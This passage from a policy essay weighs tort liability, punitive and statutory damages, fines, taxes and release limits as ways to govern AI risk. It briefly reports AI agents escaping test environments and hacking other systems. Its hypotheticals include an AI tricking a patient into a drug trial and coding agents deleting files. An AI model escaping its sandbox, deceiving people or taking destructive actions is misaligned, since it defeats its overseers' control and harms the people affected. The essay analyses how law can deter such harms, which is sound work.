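Weil's formula could in principle reward research aimed only at catastrophes, because it bases the award on N as well as on ordinary losses. In practice, it would do so only if a court could see that the risk had fallen. Expecting a court to see this seems optimistic for research on dangers that no model has yet shown outside a test. The fixed $10 billion award has the same weakness.

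### The need for recklessness

American courts generally award punitive damages only when a defendant acted with an evil motive or "reckless indifference to the rights of others". This rule makes sense for punishment but fits the multiplier badly, because the multiplier depends on the chance that a defendant escapes liability. A developer that carelessly leaks data from a million accounts may be more likely to escape liability than one that deliberately attacks a rival.

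Weil would allow punitive damages even when the defendant did not act with malice or recklessness. That would be a big change for judges to make on their own, and Weil thinks legislation is more likely. A legislature could also announce the rule before the first incident, whereas a court has to wait for a case.

Existing law may already allow punitive damages against some developers. Ramakrishnan argues that a company would invite them if it released a dangerous model and then claimed in its defense that it had no way to reduce the risk. That seems right for a company that knew about a serious danger. The argument is less likely to work against a company that never looked for the danger, so the recklessness rule gives companies another reason not to test their models too closely.

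Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could use extra damages to encourage developers to look for risks, disclose incidents and take precautions. A developer that lost a tort suit would owe more if it had failed to discover and disclose the incident, or had not taken reasonable steps to do so. It could also owe more if it had not hired competent independent evaluators to look for risks of that kind. After a catastrophe, it could owe extra for leaving out a precaution that a similar developer used and that might have prevented the harm. The extra damages could go to the plaintiff or the government.

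These payments would be easier to calculate than Weil's, because a court would have to establish what the developer did rather than how likely extinction was. But they would reward particular steps, such as hiring evaluators, instead of safety itself. Ramakrishnan doubts they could fully offset the incentive liability gives companies to avoid learning about their own risks.

### Constitutional limits

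The Supreme Court has held that the Constitution's guarantee of due process limits punitive damages, and even a legislature can't remove those limits. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), an insurer had refused to settle a claim against a driver, Curtis Campbell, and exposed him to a judgment larger than his policy covered. After a Utah jury trial and appeals, the award against the insurer stood at $1 million in compensation and $145 million in punitive damages. The Supreme Court rejected the punitive award. It said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and that when compensation was already substantial, the limit might be an amount equal to it.

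Utah's highest court defended the award partly by arguing that State Farm would be punished in at most one of every 50,000 cases, which is close to the argument for the multiplier. The Supreme Court replied that the low odds of punishment had little to do with the harm to the Campbells. Calandrillo thinks the Court's ceiling "makes zero sense from an economic analysis point of view".

The ceiling on punitive damages barely weakens deterrence if firms usually pay for the harm they cause. With punitive damages at nine times compensation, the total is ten times the loss, which is enough to deter a firm that pays one time in ten. It is too low for cases like medical negligence, where only about 2% of injured patients sue. The Court has left some room for higher ratios when an injury is hard to detect or the plaintiff's economic loss is small. In *Mathias v. Accor Economy Lodging* (2003), Judge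 Posner upheld $186,000 in punitive damages for each of two motel guests bitten by bedbugs, about 37 times their compensation. He reasoned that a wrongdoer who is caught only half the time should pay twice as much when caught.

The ceiling would defeat most of Weil's proposal. In the worked example, a limit of nine to one would reduce the punitive award from $10 billion to $900 million. The developer would then expect to pay a total of $10 million a year, about a tenth of the harm. A limit of one to one is more likely for a $100 million incident and would reduce the expected payment to $2 million a year, about a fiftieth of the harm.

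*Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) creates another obstacle. An Oregon jury awarded $821,000 in compensation and $79.5 million in punitive damages to the widow of Jesse Williams, a smoker, after her lawyer asked jurors to think about other Oregon smokers. The Supreme Court held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company directly for harm to people outside the lawsuit. Jurors may consider that harm only in deciding how blameworthy the company's conduct was.

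The Court lets judges consider harm that could have happened but didn't. In *TXO Production Corp. v. Alliance Resources* (1993), it upheld $10 million in punitive damages on $19,000 of compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme would have cost the plaintiff millions if it had succeeded. But under *Philip Morris*, this means potential harm to the plaintiff. A trillion-dollar AI catastrophe would mostly hurt other people, so a patient whom an AI system tricked into a drug trial could count only a tiny part of that harm.

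Oregon's Supreme Court eventually upheld the *Philip Morris* award on other grounds, so an award of nearly a hundred times the compensatory damages is possible. But a developer's lawyers could reasonably advise that such an award is unlikely, and that advice reduces deterrence even if some juries would have followed Weil's formula.

### Statutory damages

Legislatures can avoid some of these limits by setting damages for each violation in advance. Plaintiffs who claim these statutory damages usually don't have to prove how much they lost, which helps when the loss is small or hard to measure. They may not have to prove recklessness either.

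American copyright law allows statutory damages of $750 to $30,000 for each work infringed, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a class action over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The settlement covered about 480,000 works, at roughly $3,000 each. At trial, statutory damages for those works could have ranged from about $360 million to $72 billion.

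Anthropic probably paid far more than the authors and publishers could have proved they lost. The judge had ruled that training an AI model on books was lawful, but that Anthropic had no right to build a library of pirated copies. The direct loss was therefore closer to the price of a book, perhaps $30, than to the price of a training licence. On that view, Anthropic paid about 100 times the loss. A lawsuit over the lost sale of one book would not have been worth bringing, and a class action for $30 a copy would have cost the company about $14 million.

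A ratio of this size doesn't necessarily make statutory damages unconstitutional. In a 1919 case, the Supreme Court upheld $75 for each of two railway passengers who had been overcharged 66 cents, a ratio of more than 100 to 1. For modern copyright awards, some courts have applied the more lenient test from that case instead of the rules from *State Farm*. With statutory damages, the legislature has told companies in advance what they might have to pay, which removes one of the main objections to punitive damages.

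Statutory damages could be useful for diffuse and dignitary harms from AI. Illinois allows $1,000 for a negligent violation of its law on biometric data, such as fingerprints and face scans, and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. A person can sue without showing any injury beyond the violation itself. A similar law could give a fixed sum to everyone whose likeness appears in a sexual deepfake, so that courts would not have to put a dollar value on the harm to each person's dignity.

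Fixed sums can also be much too high when a company repeats the same violation many times. In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court held that the fast-food chain White Castle could owe damages for every scan of an employee's fingerprint, and the company estimated its exposure at more than $17 billion. Nobody had shown harm close to that amount. Illinois changed the law the next year so that each person could recover only once.

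Statutory damages would be less effective against catastrophic risk. A legislature could set a large payment for each time an AI agent breaks into someone else's server, but the amount wouldn't fall if the developer made a catastrophe less likely. As with the fixed $10 billion award, the developer would gain only by preventing the listed violations.

### Paying part of the award to a public fund

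Large awards can also create bad incentives if the plaintiff keeps all the money. In Weil's scheme, victims of a $100 million incident could collect $10.1 billion. Some people might take fewer precautions around AI systems, or even try to provoke an accident, and lawyers would bring many weak cases in the hope of winning one. Weil suggests paying part of the punitive damages into a fund for AI safety.

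Paying part of the damages to the state needn't weaken deterrence, because the developer pays the same amount whoever receives it. Some states already divide punitive awards. Oregon law assigned 60% of the award against Philip Morris to a fund for crime victims, and the company fought the state over that share for years after the Supreme Court's decision.

A public share could also help with the constitutional objection, because payment for a risk to everyone is easier to justify if the public receives the money. But courts might then treat the award more like a fine, and the Constitution separately prohibits excessive fines. The Supreme Court held in *Browning-Ferris v. Kelco* (1989) that this prohibition doesn't apply to punitive damages in a private lawsuit when the government receives no share of them. It did not decide whether the prohibition applies when the government does receive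 a share.

When a fund takes part of the punitive damages, the plaintiff's share must still be large enough to make the case worth proving. The split also affects settlements. If a plaintiff expected to win $40 million in punitive damages at trial but would have to give three quarters to the fund, both sides would prefer to settle for $20 million. The plaintiff would receive $20 million instead of $10 million, the developer would pay half as much, and the fund would get nothing. A legislature could give the fund a share of settlements too, but the parties would then have a reason to describe the whole payment as compensation.

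## Regulation, taxes and limits on release

When the state takes a share of a damages award, the award starts to resemble a fine. The state can also require precautions, tax a risky activity or keep a model off the market before anyone is hurt, without waiting for a victim to sue.

### Four tests for choosing between lawsuits and rules

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) gives four tests for choosing between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. Shavell thought the law already followed these tests fairly well, since lawsuits deal with most everyday accidents and agencies regulate many serious hazards to health and the environment.

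The distribution of knowledge about AI mostly favours liability over regulation. A developer knows how it trained its model and what went wrong in testing, and a regulator would have to learn this from the developer. Ramakrishnan points out that even independent testing groups depend on developers' cooperation for access to models, and that former employees of those developers founded many of the groups. Victims also know things that regulators don't. The supplier in the coding agent example would notice its missing records before any inspector did, and Shavell counts this use of victims' knowledge as an advantage of liability.

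Regulation has an advantage over liability for the largest harms because developers may be unable to pay for them. The developer with $10 billion had no financial reason to build a system that would reduce a disaster's harm from $200 billion to $50 billion. A regulator could order it to build the system before any disaster, and the developer would need only enough money for the system. Regulation also has an advantage when harm is diffuse or hard to trace, because the developer might escape a lawsuit.

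Liability costs money mainly after something goes wrong, whereas a regulator has to pay staff every year. This difference favours liability for the thousands of firms that deploy AI in ordinary products, but it matters much less for the few leading developers. If inspecting five of them cost $250 million a year, the inspections would pay for themselves by reducing the annual chance of a $200 billion disaster by an eighth of a percentage point.

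For catastrophes, the developer's greater knowledge of the risk favors liability, but its inability to pay for the harm favors regulation. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, found that neither system is always better and that society generally gains from using both. For example, a regulator could require every coding agent to ask before deleting files. The developer may be the only one who knows that its agent should also work in an isolated copy of the files, and the threat of damages gives it a reason to add that protection. For catastrophic risks, a regulator could require developers to study the danger and share the results, which would use their knowledge without relying on their ability to pay.

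### Whether liability discourages testing

As with defamation, liability for accidents can give developers a reason not to study their models' risks. Careful testing can help a company defend itself, but Ramakrishnan points out that the results may also help a plaintiff prove that the model caused an injury. Companies in other industries face this problem too, but American regulators can make them test chemicals or recall cars. AI developers face little regulation of that kind.

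An older result seems to point the other way. In 1992 Shavell showed that strict liability gives a firm the right incentive to find out how dangerous its activity is. Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014), in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk*, explain that this knowledge helps the firm choose better precautions, and a firm that pays for all the harm keeps the whole saving. Under negligence, whether the incentive is right depends on details such as whether courts treat a failure to investigate as careless.

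An invented example shows how both arguments can be right. A model has a 10% chance of containing a fault that would do $60 million of harm. A test costing $1 million would reveal the fault, and a $5 million repair would then reduce the harm to $10 million. Testing brings the expected total cost to $2.5 million. Without the test, it is $6 million whether or not the developer makes the repair as a precaution.

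| What victims can recover | Developer's expected cost with the test | Without the test |
|---|---|---|
| All the harm | $2.5 million | $6 million |
| 40% of the harm | $1.9 million | $2.4 million |
| All the harm if the developer tested, otherwise 40% | $2.5 million | $2.4 million |

A strictly liable developer runs the test in the first two cases. In the third, the test results help victims prove their claims, so the developer saves $100,000 by not testing and society loses $3.5 million. Shavell's result therefore depends on the developer's payments being the same whether or not it investigates. A court could restore the incentive to test in this example by presuming that the model caused the harm whenever the developer had no test results.

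Ramakrishnan thinks replacing negligence with strict liability would only partly solve the problem. Evidence that a company knew about a risk could still lead to punitive damages or a larger award for pain and suffering. Strict liability also makes evidence of causation more damaging to the developer, because the victim doesn't have to prove carelessness. For instance, a developer that releases its model openly keeps no logs of how people use it, so the victims of a cyberattack may never learn which model the attacker used. Under negligence, a court might at least decide that releasing the model that way was careless.

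Insurance can also discourage developers from investigating whether their products are dangerous. A developer that doesn't know whether its product is safe can buy insurance at a price based on the average risk, but if it investigates first, it may find that it has to pay much more. Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that a risk-averse firm may therefore prefer not to know, even when finding out costs nothing. This could weaken the case for compulsory insurance, unless insurers require testing before they offer cover.

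Simply ordering companies to disclose what they know could backfire. Polinsky and Shavell (2006) found in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* that firms may investigate more if the law lets them keep bad results private. A disclosure law for AI would work better if it also required testing. Fines can create the same problem as damages. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December 2026 that the European Commission planned formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI after both disclosed that their agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems.

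Ramakrishnan concludes that the law should require developers to investigate their risks and let independent inspectors check the work. One proposal would make a company's directors and officers personally liable after a catastrophe if the company had not hired outside investigators. That would put pressure on the people who decide whether to investigate, even if the company had no money left.

### When good regulation discourages investigation

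Regulators can investigate products themselves, but they may act too late. *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) models a firm that divides its resources between making a new product work and finding out how harmful it is, so more investigation makes the product less likely to succeed. The regulator can act only after the product is on sale. If it knows the harm, it can ban the product, or allow it and impose a fine. If it doesn't, it can investigate within its budget or try to ban the product without proof.

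The investigation should fall mainly to whichever party, the firm or the regulator, gives up less by doing it. If the firm can spare staff without much risk to the product, it should investigate. If diverting staff would probably ruin the product and the regulator can measure the harm easily, the regulator should do it. In the model, the regulator cares more about consumers than about profits, so it tends to be too cautious. The right combination of fines, limits on the regulator's budget and rules about bans can correct this.

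But that combination leaves the firm with no reason to investigate. Suppose a successful product earns $10 million. If its expected harm is moderate, the regulator allows the product when nobody knows the actual harm. The firm then keeps the whole $10 million, but has to pay a fine if it reveals the harm. If the expected harm is large, the regulator bans the product unless somebody measures the harm, and if somebody does, it imposes a fine that takes all the profit. The firm earns nothing either way, so it won't divert resources to investigating.

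A smaller fine for very harmful products would give the firm a reason to investigate, because it could avoid a ban and keep some profit. For less harmful products, the threat of a ban without proof could have the same effect. With either change, the regulator would make worse decisions about the product in exchange for better information from the firm. Competition makes each firm investigate less because it fears losing the race, but several firms together may still be more likely to discover the harm.

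The model fits AI imperfectly. Figueroa and colleagues focus on products that a firm can't easily change after discovering the harm, whereas a developer can often repair an AI system or restrict what it does. As in the testing example, the chance to repair a fault makes investigation more valuable. The regulator in their model also can't act before launch, so the model doesn't cover a law that requires developers to test first. The model does suggest fines for known harms are a poor way to encourage such tests.

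### Fines, blocking powers and injunctions

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web. A developer with $10 billion in annual revenue could owe up to $300 million. This fine is small compared with a $200 billion disaster, but regulators can impose it for a missing precaution long before a disaster happens. If the rules required the shutdown system and inspectors were sure to notice if it was missing, the developer would pay for any system that cost less than the fine.

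Such a rule works only for precautions that regulators know how to describe and check. Regulators who don't know what would make a model safe may still be able to keep it off the market. A draft bill in the US Senate would give the government power to block models. Anthropic's own draft, which uses a threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion, would restrict that power more. The Next Web reported in October that under Anthropic's draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent.

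Requiring such proof protects useful models from an overcautious regulator, but it puts the burden of proof on the government, which usually knows less about the model than the developer does. In terms of Figueroa and colleagues' model, the requirement makes a ban without proof harder, so a developer has less reason to investigate the danger unless another rule requires testing. The threshold would also leave smaller harms to other laws. A million deletions that cost $500 each would do $500 million of damage without reaching it.

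People can also ask a court for an injunction, an order to stop doing something. In November 2026 Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. According to Claims Journal, they want to block further development of the most advanced models under California's laws against unfair business practices. An injunction can work against a company that could never pay for the harm, and a court can issue one before a disaster happens. But the court would have to judge the danger in advance, without a regulator's staff. The nonprofits also cite company leaders' own warnings about AI, which gives other executives a reason to say less about the risks.

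### Early access for defenders

A limited release can give defenders a head start. Anthropic's early-access programme, Project Glasswing, let selected organisations look for flaws in their own software and in open-source code. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), a study of the programme, explains that other firms and independent security researchers had to use much weaker models.

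In *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, Gans (2026) studies how long such a head start should last and how much liability should go with it. In the model, a bank and an attacker both search for unknown flaws in the bank's software. The bank repairs whatever it finds, while the attacker needs only one flaw to break in. Early access gives the bank time to repair flaws before the attack begins, and liability affects how hard it works during that time. This liability falls on the bank, as the deployer, rather than on the AI's developer.

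Full liability isn't always best, even when the bank gets a head start. If the attacker expects the bank to repair flaws quickly, it hurries to find one before the bank does. Suppose greater liability makes the bank spend another $5 million on defence. That spending would prevent $8 million of expected harm if the attacker didn't react, but only $3 million once the attacker speeds up, so society loses $2 million.

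A longer head start reduces this problem because the bank can work while the attacker has no access. Gans finds that the best level of liability stays the same or rises as the head start gets longer, and that full liability is best if the head start is long enough. But a delay keeps the model from other users. If wider access is very valuable, a shorter head start with partial liability may be better. Depending on these tradeoffs, the best policy could be to withhold the model, release it in stages or release it immediately.

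When AI makes both sides better at finding flaws, staged access becomes the best choice in more cases, although the head start need not be longer. These results apply when the bank's initial exposure is small, and they assume that the bank repairs the flaws it finds. That assumption may be optimistic, and a long head start does little good if defenders have no time to repair what they find. Infosecurity Magazine reported in November that a review of Anthropic's public list of AI-found flaws counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers.

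### What a tax on risk would have to measure

A corrective tax, like the public charge Ben-Shahar proposed for data leaks, makes a firm pay for the harm it is expected to cause. If the tax office could measure that harm for each developer, the tax would work as well as perfect strict liability. In practice, the office would have to base the tax on something easier to observe, such as how many customers a developer has or how much computing power it uses.

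*Corrective Taxation versus Liability* (Shavell, 2010) shows the problem with setting a tax at the average harm. Suppose half of all coding agents cause $1,000 of harm per customer each year and the other half cause $9,000. A tax of $5,000 per customer matches the average, but it makes the safer agents too expensive and the more dangerous ones too cheap. It also gives developers no reason to make their agents safer, because the tax stays the same. Under liability, a developer pays more if its agent causes more harm, and the court needs to measure only the harm that happened.

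A tax can still make up for lawsuits that victims never bring. In the earlier example, a strictly liable firm that paid for a quarter of the harm spent $4 million on care and left victims to bear $15 million of expected harm. A flat tax of $15 million would raise the firm's total cost from $9 million to $24 million, the same as the cost to society, so the firm would stop selling any product worth less than $24 million. But it would still spend only $4 million on care instead of the ideal $9 million.

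If the tax replaced liability, the firm would spend nothing on care. Expected harm would rise to $100 million, and so would the correct tax. In Shavell's model, the best policy is therefore to keep full liability and use the tax only for the harm that liability doesn't cover.

Like Weil, Shavell expects taxes to suit pollution, partly because a given amount of pollutant may do similar harm whoever releases it. Some diffuse harms from AI are like pollution. An agency could test a sample of AI heating controllers, estimate how much electricity each model wastes, and charge its maker accordingly. The estimate would improve as more homes used the controllers, and the charge would fall if the maker fixed the fault.

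A rare catastrophe offers no such sample. If a $200 billion disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, the tax should be $2 billion, but if the chance is 0.1%, it should be $200 million. A tax has one advantage over damages, because a developer might be able to pay $2 billion a year even though it could never pay $200 billion at once. But a tax on computing power would encourage the developer to use less computing power without rewarding it for building the shutdown system.

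Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, use data centres as an example of something a government can measure. Utilities already record how much electricity and water the centres use. Virginia lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. Deciding how much of that electricity counts as AI use is harder, since a search engine may also produce data for training models. Companies can also move their computing to places with lower taxes.

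Like a shop's lost sales, higher electricity bills overstate the harm to society, because part of what households pay goes to power producers as profit. A corrective tax should cover the real costs, such as building new power lines, although a government might tax data centres more heavily to help the households.

Faivre and Cen think privacy loss and discrimination may be poor subjects for a tax, but they see other uses for AI taxes, including paying for inspectors. In the United States, Congress can pass major tax bills by a simple majority, while most other bills can need more votes to overcome a Senate filibuster. A tax may therefore be easier to pass than safety rules, even where rules would reduce the risk more directly.

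### Whether liability should lead or fill gaps

Weil wants liability to be the main way of governing AI, with other rules filling the gaps. Regulators are good at making companies adopt known precautions, but nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI reliably safe. A developer that expects to pay for all the harm has a reason to look for precautions no regulator has thought of. Weil adds that regulators must also estimate the danger before anything has gone wrong, while a jury can learn from how a system failed.

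Van der Merwe and colleagues would probably choose regulation over liability if they had to pick one. They see lawsuits as a stopgap until regulation arrives and a useful addition afterwards. Courts can take years to develop new law. Liability also depends on companies judging their own risks sensibly. The companies most eager to release models may be the ones that most underestimate the danger, and a minimum safety rule would bind them whatever they believed.

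They want to keep lawsuits even after regulation arrives. A company that breaks a safety rule is more likely to lose a negligence case, so damages add to the regulatory penalty. The industry may also find it harder to influence many courts in different states than one agency. Van der Merwe and colleagues are wary of giving companies immunity for following the rules, because that would remove a reason to do more than the rules require.

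Part of the disagreement is about whether legislators will improve liability law. Weil doesn't want to leave this to judges, and also wants legislatures to require more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer without insurance or enough capital couldn't deploy its model, so the plan also limits release. Weil accepts that liability would not solve the problem of competition from foreign developers, and that governments may have to help companies protect their models from state hackers.

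Weil has the better argument for ordinary accidents with identifiable victims, because developers know more than regulators and can usually pay. But for catastrophes, Weil's plan depends heavily on punitive damages that the Supreme Court's limits would probably rule out. Chen and Hua also found that regulation can do better than liability when research would reduce only extreme risks. Ramakrishnan, one of van der Merwe's co-authors, has moved further towards regulation. In 2024 Ramakrishnan argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that detailed rules might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared. By 2026 Ramakrishnan described those capabilities as "now emerging" and considered regulation before release urgent.

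The instruments fit different gaps in liability:

| Gap | Instrument that fits best | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Financial or emotional losses that courts don't compensate | A wider duty of care, or larger damages when the same precautions prevent both kinds of loss | Courts fear too many claims |
| Affronts to a person's dignity | Fixed statutory damages | The sum may be far from the real harm |
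| Insults to a whole group | Possibly none | Free speech, and no agreed measure of harm |
| Small losses spread over many people | Class actions, public enforcement or a corrective tax | Arbitration clauses, limited staff and poor data |
| Harm to elections or public trust | Rules on particular uses | Little evidence about which rules work |
| Victims who can't trace the harm | Required records, proportional liability or higher damages | Companies may avoid creating evidence |
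| Risks that developers choose not to study | Required testing with independent inspection | Inspectors depend on developers' expertise |
| Harm that remains after proper care | Strict liability or a corrective tax | Either may suppress benefits to others |
| Disasters larger than a developer can pay for | Required precautions, compulsory insurance and limits on release | Nobody can measure the risk well |
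| Disasters that leave no working courts | Limits on development and release | The government must act before it has proof |
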